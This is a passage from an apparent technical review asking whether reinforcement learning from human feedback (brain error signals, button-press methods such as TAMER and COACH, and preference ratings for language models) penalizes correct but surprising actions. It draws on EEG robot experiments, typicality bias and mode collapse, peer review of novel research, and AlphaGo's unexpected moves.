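These results show that noisy ErrPs can guide learning, at least in small tasks. Most systems did better with more accurate decoders. In Akinola and colleagues' obstacle task, the benefit became unreliable below 65 percent accuracy, and results were worst near 60 percent. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that the results cover only five of the seven participants, because the decoder was not accurate enough for the other two. A later system by Wang and colleagues asked for feedback only when the agent was unsure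 and stored only feedback the model was confident about. It learned faster even at 55 to 60 percent accuracy. Both methods target random mistakes, and a confidence filter would still keep a consistent reaction to surprise.

Akinola and colleagues also used the feedback in a way that could limit the harm from mistakes in it. A model of the observer's judgments guided the robot only at the start, when it rarely reached the target by chance. The robot then learned from the task reward alone. If the observer had wrongly discouraged a good route, the robot could still have found it, as long as it kept exploring.

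Xu and colleagues extended the method in 2020 to three simple games played on a grid. They recorded people watching a game called Catch, in which a cart has to catch a falling egg, and assumed that the best move was always known. They then used the decoder trained on Catch on a maze game without retraining it. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a decoder trained on the maze itself scored 0.89. This suggests that the Catch decoder had learned a reaction at least partly common to both games, which could be a reaction to error or to surprise.

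Observers judged every move in 10 or 20 maze games before the agent began to train. The system used these judgments to estimate how much the observer valued each move, and turned the estimates into an extra reward. It multiplied this reward by 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games the agent had played in training. The multiplier fell from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.07 after 300, so the agent eventually learned almost entirely from the real outcome. Agents learned up to 2.25 times as fast with the recordings of five observers as without them. They needed about 506 judgments on average, compared with about 2,070 when an observer judged every move during training.

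In an analysis of 12 observers, the decoder recognized 73 percent of wrong maze moves and 70 percent of correct ones. At those rates, 62 percent of the moves the decoder flagged as wrong would actually be correct if 20 percent of the agent's moves were wrong, and 89 percent would be if only 5 percent were wrong. It therefore makes sense to give the feedback less weight as the agent improves, even if correct moves never surprise the observers.

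### Robot arms and recorded brain signals

Two experiments from 2025 applied ErrPs to the harder problem of controlling a simulated robot arm among obstacles. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four objects to a goal. One set of agents received a sparse reward, given only for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. A second set also received a reward for staying close to a planned path, which made the reward dense. A third set received the sparse reward plus 1 − d from an ErrP decoder. Each agent trained for 150,000 steps.

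| Reward | Success in the middle third of training | Success in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus ErrP | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 25% | 54% |

The improvement over the sparse reward is large. The paper calls the ErrP agents comparable to the dense-reward agents, which is generous given a gap of 15 percentage points, though success rates had standard deviations of around 40 points. Most decoders were 70 to 90 percent accurate, and agents improved even with some of the weaker ones. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment and results, so it does not count as a replication.

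However, the brain signals came from an existing public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, whose 12 participants never watched this arm. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which participants pressed a key for left, right or up, and a real robot turned its head in that direction or another. The robot turned the wrong way in 35 percent of trials, so a person who had learned the frequencies would have found an error more surprising (1.5 bits) than a correct response (0.6 bits). Every correct response was also the one the person had just asked for, so a decoder trained on this dataset has no examples of a correct action that the observer did not expect.

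The simulated arm then received feedback from replayed segments of these recordings. The paper says the segments were aligned in time, but it doesn't explain how the system chose which segment to replay after a new arm movement. If it replayed "error" segments when the arm broke a programmed rule, the agent learned from a noisy copy of that rule. If it chose segments without regard to the arm's behavior, the feedback contained no information about which movements were bad. Either way, no person reacted to the arm's route, so the experiment can show how well an agent learns from a signal with realistic decoder noise, but not what people would have thought of an unusual route.

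Kim, Shin and Jang used the same dataset in their later experiment, where they trained a seven-joint arm for 250,000 steps. They trained each participant's decoder on data from the other 11 people, so a new user can use the decoder without calibration. But all 12 people had done the same head-turning task, so the decoder could still have learned a shared reaction to surprise.

The experiment's main contribution is a comparison of different weights for the neural feedback:

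| Weight (w) | Success | Path efficiency | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.73 | 1.86 |

*Path efficiency compares the length of the ideal path with the length of the arm's path. Higher is better.*

Success peaked at a weight of 0.3, and at 0.5 the agents did worse than with no neural feedback. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplified the noise in the ErrPs and made the arm too cautious, since it also had the fewest collisions. The collision figures are weak evidence that the arm was too cautious, because they rise and fall several times as the weight increases and have standard deviations of 9 to 16. Success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 points, so the position of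 the peak is uncertain. However, at a weight of 0.3, agents learned faster than with the task reward alone for nearly all of the 12 participants' decoders.

Surprise at the arm's movements can't have made it overcautious here, because nobody saw them, though observers who penalized bold but effective movements might have that effect in other cases. The decoder's noise, or the way the system matched recordings to movements, is a more likely explanation.

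The best weight was different in the earlier arm experiment, where 0.7 gave faster learning and higher final returns than 0.1 or 0.4. The two experiments used different tasks, training lengths and reward formulas. The formulas, 1 − d and 0.5 − d, differ only by a constant, which does not change which policy is best if all episodes are equally long. But the differences in task and training length are enough to make a weight from one experiment a poor guide for another.

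Even a small weight can matter because neural feedback arrives at every step, while the task reward is rare. At a weight of 0.3, feedback over a 1,000-step episode can total anywhere from −150 to +150. Suppose two routes both succeed, but d averages 0.2 on the familiar route and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one. Over 100 steps, the unfamiliar route earns 9 points less than the familiar one. Whether the agent abandons the unfamiliar route depends on how many points its advantage at the task is worth. The researchers chose a weight by comparing agents' performance on measures that didn't depend on brain signals. Someone who used ErrPs because no such measure existed couldn't use this method to tell that the weight was too high.

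Some newer work replaces EEG with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) maps these signals to different levels of agent performance, as a first step toward training on them. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) trains a robot on a limited set of recordings. The neural signal changes the reward, the estimated value of each action and the priority given to past experiences when the robot relearns from them. If people's surprise affected the signal and was misread as agent error, the mistake would affect all three.

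### Large and small errors

A detector that measured how bad an action was would be more useful than a yes-or-no signal. In one early experiment, Iturrate and colleagues told two people that a simulated robot arm should reach for the middle of five positions. Reaching next to it was a small error, and farther away was a large one. A decoder distinguished large from small errors with about 70 percent accuracy for one person and 60 percent for the other. The agent lost 1 point for a large error and 0.5 for a small one, and it usually learned to reach for a target the person had chosen.

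From the same recordings, a decoder could distinguish errors to the left from errors to the right with more than 80 percent accuracy for both people. Direction was unrelated to how bad an error was, so the decoder could evidently pick up other features of the movement. Later attempts to measure the size of errors failed. When four people watched a real robot arm, a decoder separated errors from correct actions with 80 percent accuracy but could not tell large errors from small ones, even though the experimenters had explained the difference to them. When Spüler and Niethammer made a cursor veer off by 45, 90 or 180 degrees, larger deviations did not produce larger ErrPs.

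Xu and colleagues' decoder detected 77 percent of moves into a wrong cell of the maze and 72 percent of errors in which the agent stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most easily detected errors were moves into a wrong cell. The researchers suggest that some errors matter more to observers than others, but a simpler explanation is that movement is easier to notice.

Wirth and colleagues looked for graded positive feedback instead. According to Poole and Lee, Wirth's group could use the P300 to distinguish a robot's step toward a goal from its arrival there. Arriving is arguably more correct than getting closer, but it also happens less often, and the P300 is larger for rare events. Graded ErrPs would have the same ambiguity, because larger errors are often less expected. To show that a signal measures how bad an error is, an experiment would need small and large errors that observers expected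 equally.

### Could these experiments have revealed the problem?

None of these studies directly tested whether training on ErrPs penalizes correct but unexpected actions, though some came closer than others. Such a test may exist elsewhere. A direct test would measure what observers expected before each action, then compare how often the decoder flagged correct actions as errors when they were expected and when they were not.

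| Experiments | Did observers know the best action? | Were any correct actions unexpected? | Could the agent outperform the observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | Yes, they knew the target | Not measured | Hardly |
| Learning gestures | Yes, they decided what the gestures meant | Perhaps early in training, but not measured | No |
| Guessing from gaze | No, they learned afterward whether they had guessed right | Correct guesses were less likely than wrong ones at first | Not a fair comparison, since they succeeded or failed together |
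| Obstacles and mazes | Probably | Not measured | Only slightly |
| Comparing clips | Not necessarily | Not measured | Yes |
| 2025 robot arms | Nobody watched the arm | Nobody had expectations about it | Possibly, but there was no observer to outperform |

In most of these tasks, the observer already knew the answer and the agent had to discover it. Training then succeeds if the agent learns to do what the observer expects, so detecting either error or surprise would produce good results. A grid can have several equally short routes to a target, so a correct move could still have surprised an observer who expected another route. The experimenters did not ask observers which route they expected.

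The guessing game comes closer to separating surprise from error. A person who guesses at random among three objects is wrong two-thirds of the time, so in the first few rounds being right should be more surprising than being wrong. If the decoder responded to surprise, it should have raised more false alarms after correct guesses early on than later, when people were usually right. The published results give overall accuracy but not this comparison. The ErrPs also followed feedback on the person's own guess, which makes them closer to the FRN than to an observer's response to an agent.

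In the experiment with clips by Luo and colleagues, people watched two clips and silently decided which they preferred, and the computer then selected one at random. An ErrP meant that the computer had selected the clip they had not preferred. Because each clip had an even chance of selection, an unusual movement did not make the selection itself more surprising. People could still have disliked a clip because the movement was unfamiliar, but that bias would also affect stated comparisons. Agents trained on ErrPs performed worse than those trained on stated preferences, but their feedback was also noisier, so the difference can't be attributed to surprise.

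The maze data from Xu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that surprise at correct moves is not a large problem in simple tasks. They averaged the decoder's accuracy for each distinct move over all observers. For correct moves, these averages had a mean of 75 percent and a standard deviation of only 7 points. If observers had consistently reacted to some correct moves as errors, accuracy for those moves would have been much lower and the spread wider. A move that the decoder flagged as an error half of the time would be more than three standard deviations below the mean. But the maze was small and its target visible, so it may not have contained any correct moves that people found strange.

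One study reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues did link ErrPs to a robot's predictability. Participants guided a robot arm by hand through positions in which it is hard to control, and the researchers compared methods for handling those positions. Participants preferred the method that made the robot more predictable, and their ErrPs were weaker with it, as would be expected if ErrPs reflect surprise. But that method also responded faster, so participants may have been reacting to the robot's better performance as well as its predictability.

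## Reading button presses, ratings and comparisons

Button presses and ratings need no brain decoder, but designers still have to decide what they mean. TAMER and COACH, the two button-press methods introduced earlier, interpret the same press differently, which matters when an agent does something its trainer did not expect.

TAMER assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind. When the agent takes action a in state s, TAMER treats the feedback H(s, a) as an estimate of the total reward that would follow if the agent took that action and then kept to the ideal policy. It chooses its predictions Ĥ to minimize

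Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

over all the feedback so far. If the assumption holds, an action deserves the same feedback in a given state whatever the agent usually does there. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues calls this policy-independent feedback. COACH assumes policy-dependent feedback, in which an action earns praise for being better than the agent's usual behavior.

### The virtual dog experiment

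In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on what the agent usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

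The dog's behavior was scripted rather than learned. For two rounds it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the detour. All participants therefore judged the same first step of the third round, and only the dog's behavior in the first two rounds differed.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

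Participants tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The group with the bad dog differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. A fixed value for the action cannot explain why feedback depended on the dog's earlier behavior.

The results also suggest that these participants were not simply penalizing surprise. The dog departed from its earlier route in the bad and good groups but repeated it in the alright group. The repeated step received the lowest average feedback, though it should have received the highest if surprise alone had lowered the ratings. The two departures received feedback of opposite signs. But participants could see the whole grid, so they could easily tell whether a departure was an improvement.

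The advantage does not fit the results perfectly either. Repeating the usual behavior has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave the alright dog's step clearly negative feedback, perhaps because they were comparing it with the good route they had seen in the examples. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's past behavior, but not that people report the advantage exactly.

### When feedback relative to expectation helps

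COACH puts the trainer's feedback f directly into the rule that changes the policy:

change in θ = η × f × ∇ log π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, η sets the step size, and ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way.

On average, the rule improves the policy if the expected feedback equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that does not depend on the action. If f were just v(s), its average effect over the actions the agent samples would be

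v(s) × Σ π(s, a) ∇ log π(s, a) = v(s) × ∇ Σ π(s, a) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A trainer can therefore be too harsh or too generous in a given state without misdirecting the agent, as long as the bias is the same for every action. A surprise penalty does not cancel, because it is larger for some actions than for others.

The advantage is the special case in which v(s) is V(s), the total reward expected from the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH on the fact that the advantage is the average of a signed prediction error. This kind of feedback depends on expectations but is still useful for training.

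The earlier calculation had two actions, a familiar one with quality 0.6 and a new one with quality 0.8. If the agent takes the new action 10 percent of the time, its average quality is 0.62. The table shows how four evaluators who know the agent's habits would react.

| Evaluator's feedback | Familiar action | New action | Effect on the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true advantage | −0.02 | +0.18 | More likely |
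| The advantage, but believing the new action is worth 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.09 | Less likely |
| The true advantage minus 0.1 × surprise | −0.03 | −0.05 | Less likely |
| The size of the prediction error, always scored as negative | −0.02 | −0.18 | Less likely |

*Surprise uses natural logarithms. All numbers are illustrative.*

The first evaluator is pleasantly surprised, and this helps the agent. The new action earns the most praise while it is rare, and the praise fades toward zero as the agent adopts the action. The last evaluator is just as surprised, but the system treats every surprise as negative feedback, so it punishes the new action more the better that action is. A brain decoder that treated any large prediction error as a mistake by the agent would do the same.

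The second evaluator reports honestly but misjudges the new action. No formula for interpreting feedback can correct this, because a worse action would have drawn the same reaction. The evaluator needs better information, such as the action's eventual result. When results are visible, people can sometimes accurately judge performance better than their own. The survey describes work by Warnell and colleagues in which agents trained on human feedback played better than their trainers.

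Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to the video game Minecraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agents learned tasks from raw images and 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Trainers could give only −1, 0 or +1, so the feedback had a sign but no magnitude. This makes a trainer's standard more important, because someone who expects a quality of 0.9 would give −1 to both actions in the example, and the agent could not learn which is better.

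The Minecraft agent also always took its most probable action, because trainers find a random mixture of actions hard to judge. The cancellation shown above assumes that the agent samples its actions at random. If it always takes the same one, an overly harsh trainer discourages that action, however good it is, and never gets to praise promising actions that are less probable.

### Fading praise and convergence

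Advantage feedback can mislead an agent that treats feedback as fixed values. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward. Because earlier training had included many rewards for staying, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying when it received only one. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

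In this case the agent unlearned a correct action that its trainer had come to expect. The error came from how the method interpreted the feedback, not from the trainer's judgment. A trainer might also praise a second-best action while the agent is still choosing the worst one, then punish that same action once the agent has learned the best one. COACH can use both reactions, but TAMER would treat them as contradictory estimates of the same value.

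The robot learned all five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three and failed to learn the two that required combining simpler behaviors. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew the methods and deliberately gave less praise over time. The comparison therefore shows that COACH suits this style of training, but it doesn't show that most trainers would get the same results.

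According to the survey, some ordinary trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones. Silence after an unfamiliar action could therefore mean approval, disapproval or uncertainty. Researchers have also changed what trainers mean by silence by giving them different instructions.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether one method could handle several kinds of feedback. They considered three:

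- Reward feedback gives the immediate reward for a step.
- Policy feedback gives 1 if the action is the one the trainer would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the agent's current behavior.

They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three. The proof guarantees convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the method can settle without having found the best policy.

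The modification concerns delayed rewards. Many tasks use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, going left is worth about 4 at first and about 14 in total, while going right is worth about 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6. The original COACH leaves out γ and can choose left even when right is better. Shah and colleagues still expect the original COACH to converge when the feedback is the advantage.

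These results assume that the trainer gives the specified feedback consistently, so they do not cover a trainer who mistakes surprise for error. With policy feedback, an action better than the trainer's choice scores 0, the same as a blunder. Even if training converges as intended, the agent therefore learns to copy the trainer's policy, including its mistakes.

### Typicality bias in comparisons of text

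Typicality bias is a preference for familiar or predictable text when quality is equal. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. In their 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether these tendencies affect the judgments used to train language models. They treat the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus α times the log probability that a base model gives it, where α is the strength of the typicality bias. A base model has been trained to predict large amounts of text but not yet trained further to be a useful assistant.

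This is the earlier surprise-penalized reward, with the base model's probabilities in place of the evaluator's. The substitution is practical because nobody asked the evaluators what they expected. But a specialist may expect a phrase that is rare in general text, and a common phrase may surprise a newcomer.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under the base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They averaged the log probability over each answer's tokens (words and word fragments) so that long answers wouldn't seem improbable just because of their length.

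The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, which means winning about 59 percent of comparisons instead of 50. In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, and got lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

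Matching on correctness makes this much better evidence than a simple correlation, but correctness is only one part of quality. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater should reward that. Correctness ratings are also imperfect. If raters underestimated the correctness of typical answers, the estimate of the bias would be too high. If they overestimated it, matching would hide some of the bias and the estimate would be too low.

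Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. At this sample size, the lowest figure is not distinguishable from chance. These comparisons did not control for correctness, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. One of the datasets contained judgments by GPT-4 instead of people, and AI judges can have a familiarity bias of their own.

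### Whether typicality bias narrows a model's output

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and gives the same one, about a coffee that "got mugged", every time. This loss of variety is called mode collapse. The earlier formula for the penalized optimum shows that a positive α makes already common answers more common. When many answers are equally good, typicality can determine which one the model favors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality plays a central role in mode collapse.

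The size of the estimate does not establish this, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. If two equally good answers of this length start with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the KL penalty β is 0.1, using 0.57 in the formula would raise the first to 94 percent, while using 0.0057 would raise it only to about 61 percent. A smaller β would make the effect larger, but the published estimate would still need to be divided by the answer's length before being used in the formula.

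The timing of the loss is another reason for doubt. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of the Olmo 3 language model through training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct versions first went through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning.

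| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

*Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety.*

Most of the loss came before the models had seen any comparisons. The Think version had learned from examples written by only two other models, which may explain why it lost so much at that stage. Comparisons mattered more for Instruct, where DPO accounted for about a third of the total loss. But some of its comparisons came from a GPT model, so that third does not measure human bias. Human bias could also have entered earlier, if the models that wrote the examples had learned from human preferences.

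Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. These can differ in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will often produce less varied output. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a programming test. A fall in variety therefore does not measure how many good, unfamiliar answers training has suppressed.

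Mode collapse can also occur without biased judgments. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that common training objectives tend to favor a narrow set of answers even when correct answers earn equal rewards. In the formula used earlier, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a correct answer that starts rare stays rare. A small β magnifies slight differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward.

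Further training does not always reduce variety either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers to the same prompt matched for models and for people. On survey questions, three of four models initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models were more varied than people and others less. Supervised fine-tuning on more human data brought both kinds of model closer to the human level. This does not rule out typicality bias, because the models learned from human answers, not human preferences.

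The evidence for a typicality bias in ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes most mode collapse. To measure its contribution, researchers could train one model on the original comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the estimated bias removed, then compare the results. They would also need to know how much quality raters will give up for familiarity. If raters favor the familiar option only when choosing between equally good jokes, the bias reduces variety without causing false rejections, in which a correct answer loses because it is unfamiliar.

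### How reviewers judge novel research

Scientific review provides evidence from outside AI on how experts judge unfamiliar work. In a grant review experiment, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that highly novel proposals received lower scores (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*). They counted a proposal as more novel if it combined medical subject terms that had not appeared together in earlier publications.

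Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found no such penalty in journal review. They counted a manuscript as more novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. One looked at new pairs of medical terms, which describe a proposal's subject, and the other at unusual pairs of cited journals, which describe the literature a manuscript draws on. Neither measured what reviewers expected, and reviewers might not find either kind of pair surprising. The journal study was also observational. Authors choose where to submit, and those with unusual work may send it to journals only when the results are strong.

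Reviewers of a manuscript can also see results, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the idea will work. The first two evaluators in the table of reactions differ in the same way, since only one could recognize that the new action was good. This difference could explain why novelty lowered scores in one setting but not in the other, though neither study tested this.

The grant reviewers may have been right to give novel proposals lower scores, since untested combinations of ideas may fail more often. They scored the proposals before anyone had done the research, so the scores alone cannot show whether novel proposals were wrongly marked down.

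## Using expert reactions to unfamiliar Go and chess moves

Go and chess players can usually find out whether an unfamiliar move was good, because every game has a result and programs far stronger than any person can check the moves. This makes it easier to see how well an expert's first reaction separates good unfamiliar moves from bad ones. In grant review, by comparison, reviewers may never learn whether a proposal they marked down would have worked.

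The best-known reactions come from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How two professionals reacted to move 37

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the top rank), provided the English commentary. In the second game, on March 10, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players normally make this move on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. The opponent gets a narrow strip of territory, and the attacker gains influence over the center. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, which offered Lee a wider strip. By the usual standards this looked like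 a bad trade, because Lee's extra territory was definite while AlphaGo's benefit was hard to measure.

A commentator said "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Someone who suspects that a stone is on the wrong point has not yet judged the move, but pressing a feedback button at that moment could have recorded the doubt as disapproval.

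In his comments, Redmond expressed surprise at the move but didn't reject it. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that he said after the game that AlphaGo had made some "innovative and dangerous looking moves, but managed to make them work". The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that move 37 had really surprised him and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. He had found AlphaGo's openings in an earlier match too orthodox and was glad to see it play less conventionally, so the move fit his idea of how AlphaGo should play even though he hadn't predicted it.

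The opponent in that earlier match was Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost all five games in October 2015. Fan found move 37 strange but beautiful, according to an interviewer in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In a statement for a 2019 exhibition, he said the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it, but also called it a moment of inspiration. By then he had written match commentaries for DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, so he was not a neutral judge.

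Later analysis suggests that move 37 was good, though perhaps not the best. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer Go program, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move. If that exchange would have improved AlphaGo's chances, move 37 was, strictly speaking, a small error. The move also did not clearly decide the game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called it critical, but Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and fell behind after a few slack moves.

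### What "one in ten thousand" measures

The one-in-ten-thousand figure for move 37 equals 13.3 bits of surprise. It describes how likely the move was to be played, though some misreport it as AlphaGo's chance of winning. Redmond heard from a DeepMind programmer that it was the chance of the move being played. After the match, Google called it the chance of a human playing the move, and Fan described it the same way in 2019. All three accounts rest on DeepMind's data, so they do not confirm each other independently.

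The confusion is understandable because AlphaGo calculated both kinds of probability. Chris Maddison, who contributed to the program, told the University of Toronto that its policy network imitated human experts' moves, while its value network predicted the chance of winning from a position. The figure for move 37 is the probability that a model of human experts assigned to the move, and nobody asked Redmond or Lee for their own estimates beforehand.

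AlphaGo could choose such an improbable move because it used human expectations to guide its search but not to make the final decision. In simplified form, it explored the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result predicted for the move so far, P is the probability the policy network assigns to it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is the same for all the moves being compared. A familiar move with P = 0.5 starts with a bonus 5,000 times as large as an unfamiliar move with P = 0.0001. After the search has tried the familiar move 4,999 times, its bonus is no larger than the untried move's, and predicted results matter more. By contrast, the term α log p(a) in the surprise-penalized reward described earlier does not shrink as evidence about the action accumulates.

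Human expectations could still have kept AlphaGo from finding the move. Redmond said it was on the edge of the program's search. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) reasons that the move's high value must have come from AlphaGo's games against itself. He adds that with different random choices in training, the program might never have explored such moves.

### Move 78 and the mistakes that followed

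In game 4, on March 13, Lee was behind when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo replied badly, and Lee won. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" that day, in comments published in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Other professionals called it "God's Touch". DeepMind gave move 78 a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37.

Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game and was convinced that move 78 didn't work. He would therefore have rated the move more favorably on March 13 than on March 14. In this case a surprising move drew too much praise at first, perhaps because Redmond already knew it had won the game.

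A move that fails against the best reply is not necessarily an error, because every alternative may be worse. In the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, one strong amateur argued that AlphaGo had a better reply but that move 78 was still Lee's best choice. Raters could therefore score the same move differently depending on whether they ask if it works or if there was a better move.

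AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a real mistake. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* reports that some commentators had already wondered whether the program's unusual moves were mistakes, and that the moves usually were not. An evaluator who had learned from those false alarms to trust AlphaGo might have excused this move too. The better reply was also easy to miss. Participants in the online discussion reported that the professional An Younggil had not seen it while watching, although one amateur said it was the first move that came to mind.

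The program's own evaluation was no better. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Once AlphaGo was behind, it played several bad moves that looked strange and did lose points.

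### The apparent mistake in game 5

In the last game, AlphaGo let Lee capture a group of its stones when it seemed able to save them. Redmond said that move 48 looked like a mistake, but he estimated that it lost only about 5 points. Fan (2016), in *Game 5*, identified move 58 as the apparent blunder, probably in the same sequence of play. He had access to AlphaGo's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The estimate was 56 percent at move 26, above 70 percent by move 68 and 92 percent at move 144.

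Fan called the choice foolish for a player looking for the best move, and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game. But the captured stones still made a later attack possible. Neither the steady estimate nor AlphaGo's win shows that the sacrifice was sound. The same kind of estimate had been badly wrong in game 4, and Fan suspected that Lee's unexpected gain made him too cautious at move 79, a move Fan thought Lee may have regretted more than any other in the match.

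| Move | Early reaction | Later assessment | Result for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37, game 2 | Surprise, with some doubt | Good, though perhaps not the best | Won |
| Lee's move 78, game 4 | Surprise and praise | Fails against the right reply, but may have been the best choice | Won |
| AlphaGo's move 79, game 4 | Unusual, but at least one professional missed the better reply | A mistake | Lost |
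| AlphaGo's late moves, game 4 | Strange | Lost points | Lost |
| AlphaGo's move 48 or 58, game 5 | Looked like a mistake | Cost some points, but its effect on the chance of winning is uncertain | Won |

Surprise did not separate the good moves from the bad ones. Moves 37 and 78 had the same estimated probability, although one held up much better under analysis. But these moves are famous because they were unusual or decisive, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all surprising moves are errors. An evaluator would need that share to apply Bayes' rule.

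### Game results as a check on expert reactions

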